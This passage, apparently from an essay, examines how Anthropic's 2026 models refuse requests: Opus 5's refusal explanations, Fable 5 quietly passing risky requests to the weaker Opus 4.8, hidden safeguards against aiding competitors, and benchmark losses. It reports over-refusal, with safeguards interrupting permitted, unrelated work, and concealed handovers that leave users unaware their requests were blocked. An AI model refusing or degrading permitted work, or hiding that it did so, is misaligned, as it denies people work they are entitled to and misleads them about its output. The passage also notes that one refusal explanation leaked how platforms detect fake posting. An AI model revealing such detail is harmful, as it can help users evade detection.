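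Anthropic's later models have moved toward explaining their refusals more. In the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model's refusals discussed what was wrong with a request more often than those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When it gave only part of an answer, it more often stated what it wouldn't produce and why. This should make users less likely to mistake a refusal for a malfunction, but the explanations sometimes revealed too much. When the model refused to help with coordinated fake posting on social media, its explanation included enough detail to help a user anticipate how platforms detect it. An explanation of why a chatbot won't write fake reviews could easily do the same.

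### Passing requests to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a different kind of safeguard with Claude Fable 5, which could hand requests detected as risky to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. The company offers the same underlying model to approved organizations as Mythos and, with stronger safeguards, to everyone as Fable. In the system card, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for the model itself, but handovers were common on some tasks. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the same system card, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8.

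When a model hands a request to another model, the user still gets an answer and so may not think of the handover as a refusal. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, users were convinced it had become less intelligent. An outside testing firm soon found that the model hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

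If this account is right, it is the clearest case of the malfunction reading among the complaints. People noticed worse work and concluded that the product had deteriorated, but a rule had redirected their requests. Their complaints arose from a decision they couldn't see and had little to do with long experience of obedient machines. However, the account comes from one developer's blog and gives no figures for how many users believed the product had deteriorated or how many had seen a notice.

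Anthropic seems to have meant users to notice most of these safeguards. The company's *System Card* for Fable 5, as quoted by a reader on the forum Hacker News, contrasts the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry with another set that limits the model's usefulness for building competing AI systems. It says the second set "will not be visible to the user," which implies that users could see the others at work. But paddo describes the handovers as quiet. Perhaps the notices were easy to miss, or didn't appear in every program people used to access the model.

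The invisible safeguards rule out acceptance, because people cannot regard a refusal as legitimate if they don't know about it. An engineer who gets poor help with a training system can only conclude that the model is bad at the job. Anthropic adopted the policy to avoid speeding up competitors who were willing to break its terms, and announcing each intervention would have helped them get around the safeguards. But people with a legitimate purpose would be misled in the same way, and any who learned of the policy would have grounds to suspect a hidden refusal behind every mediocre answer.

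By September, Anthropic was more open about how safeguards reduced its models' performance. Its results for Fable 5.1 showed the model's scores beside those of Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers can see from this comparison that the safeguards make mistakes, but not which of their own requests were affected.

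The safeguards remained in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for access to Mythos. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the safeguards can therefore ask the company for an exception, but only after realizing that a safeguard, rather than a lack of ability, caused the poor answer.
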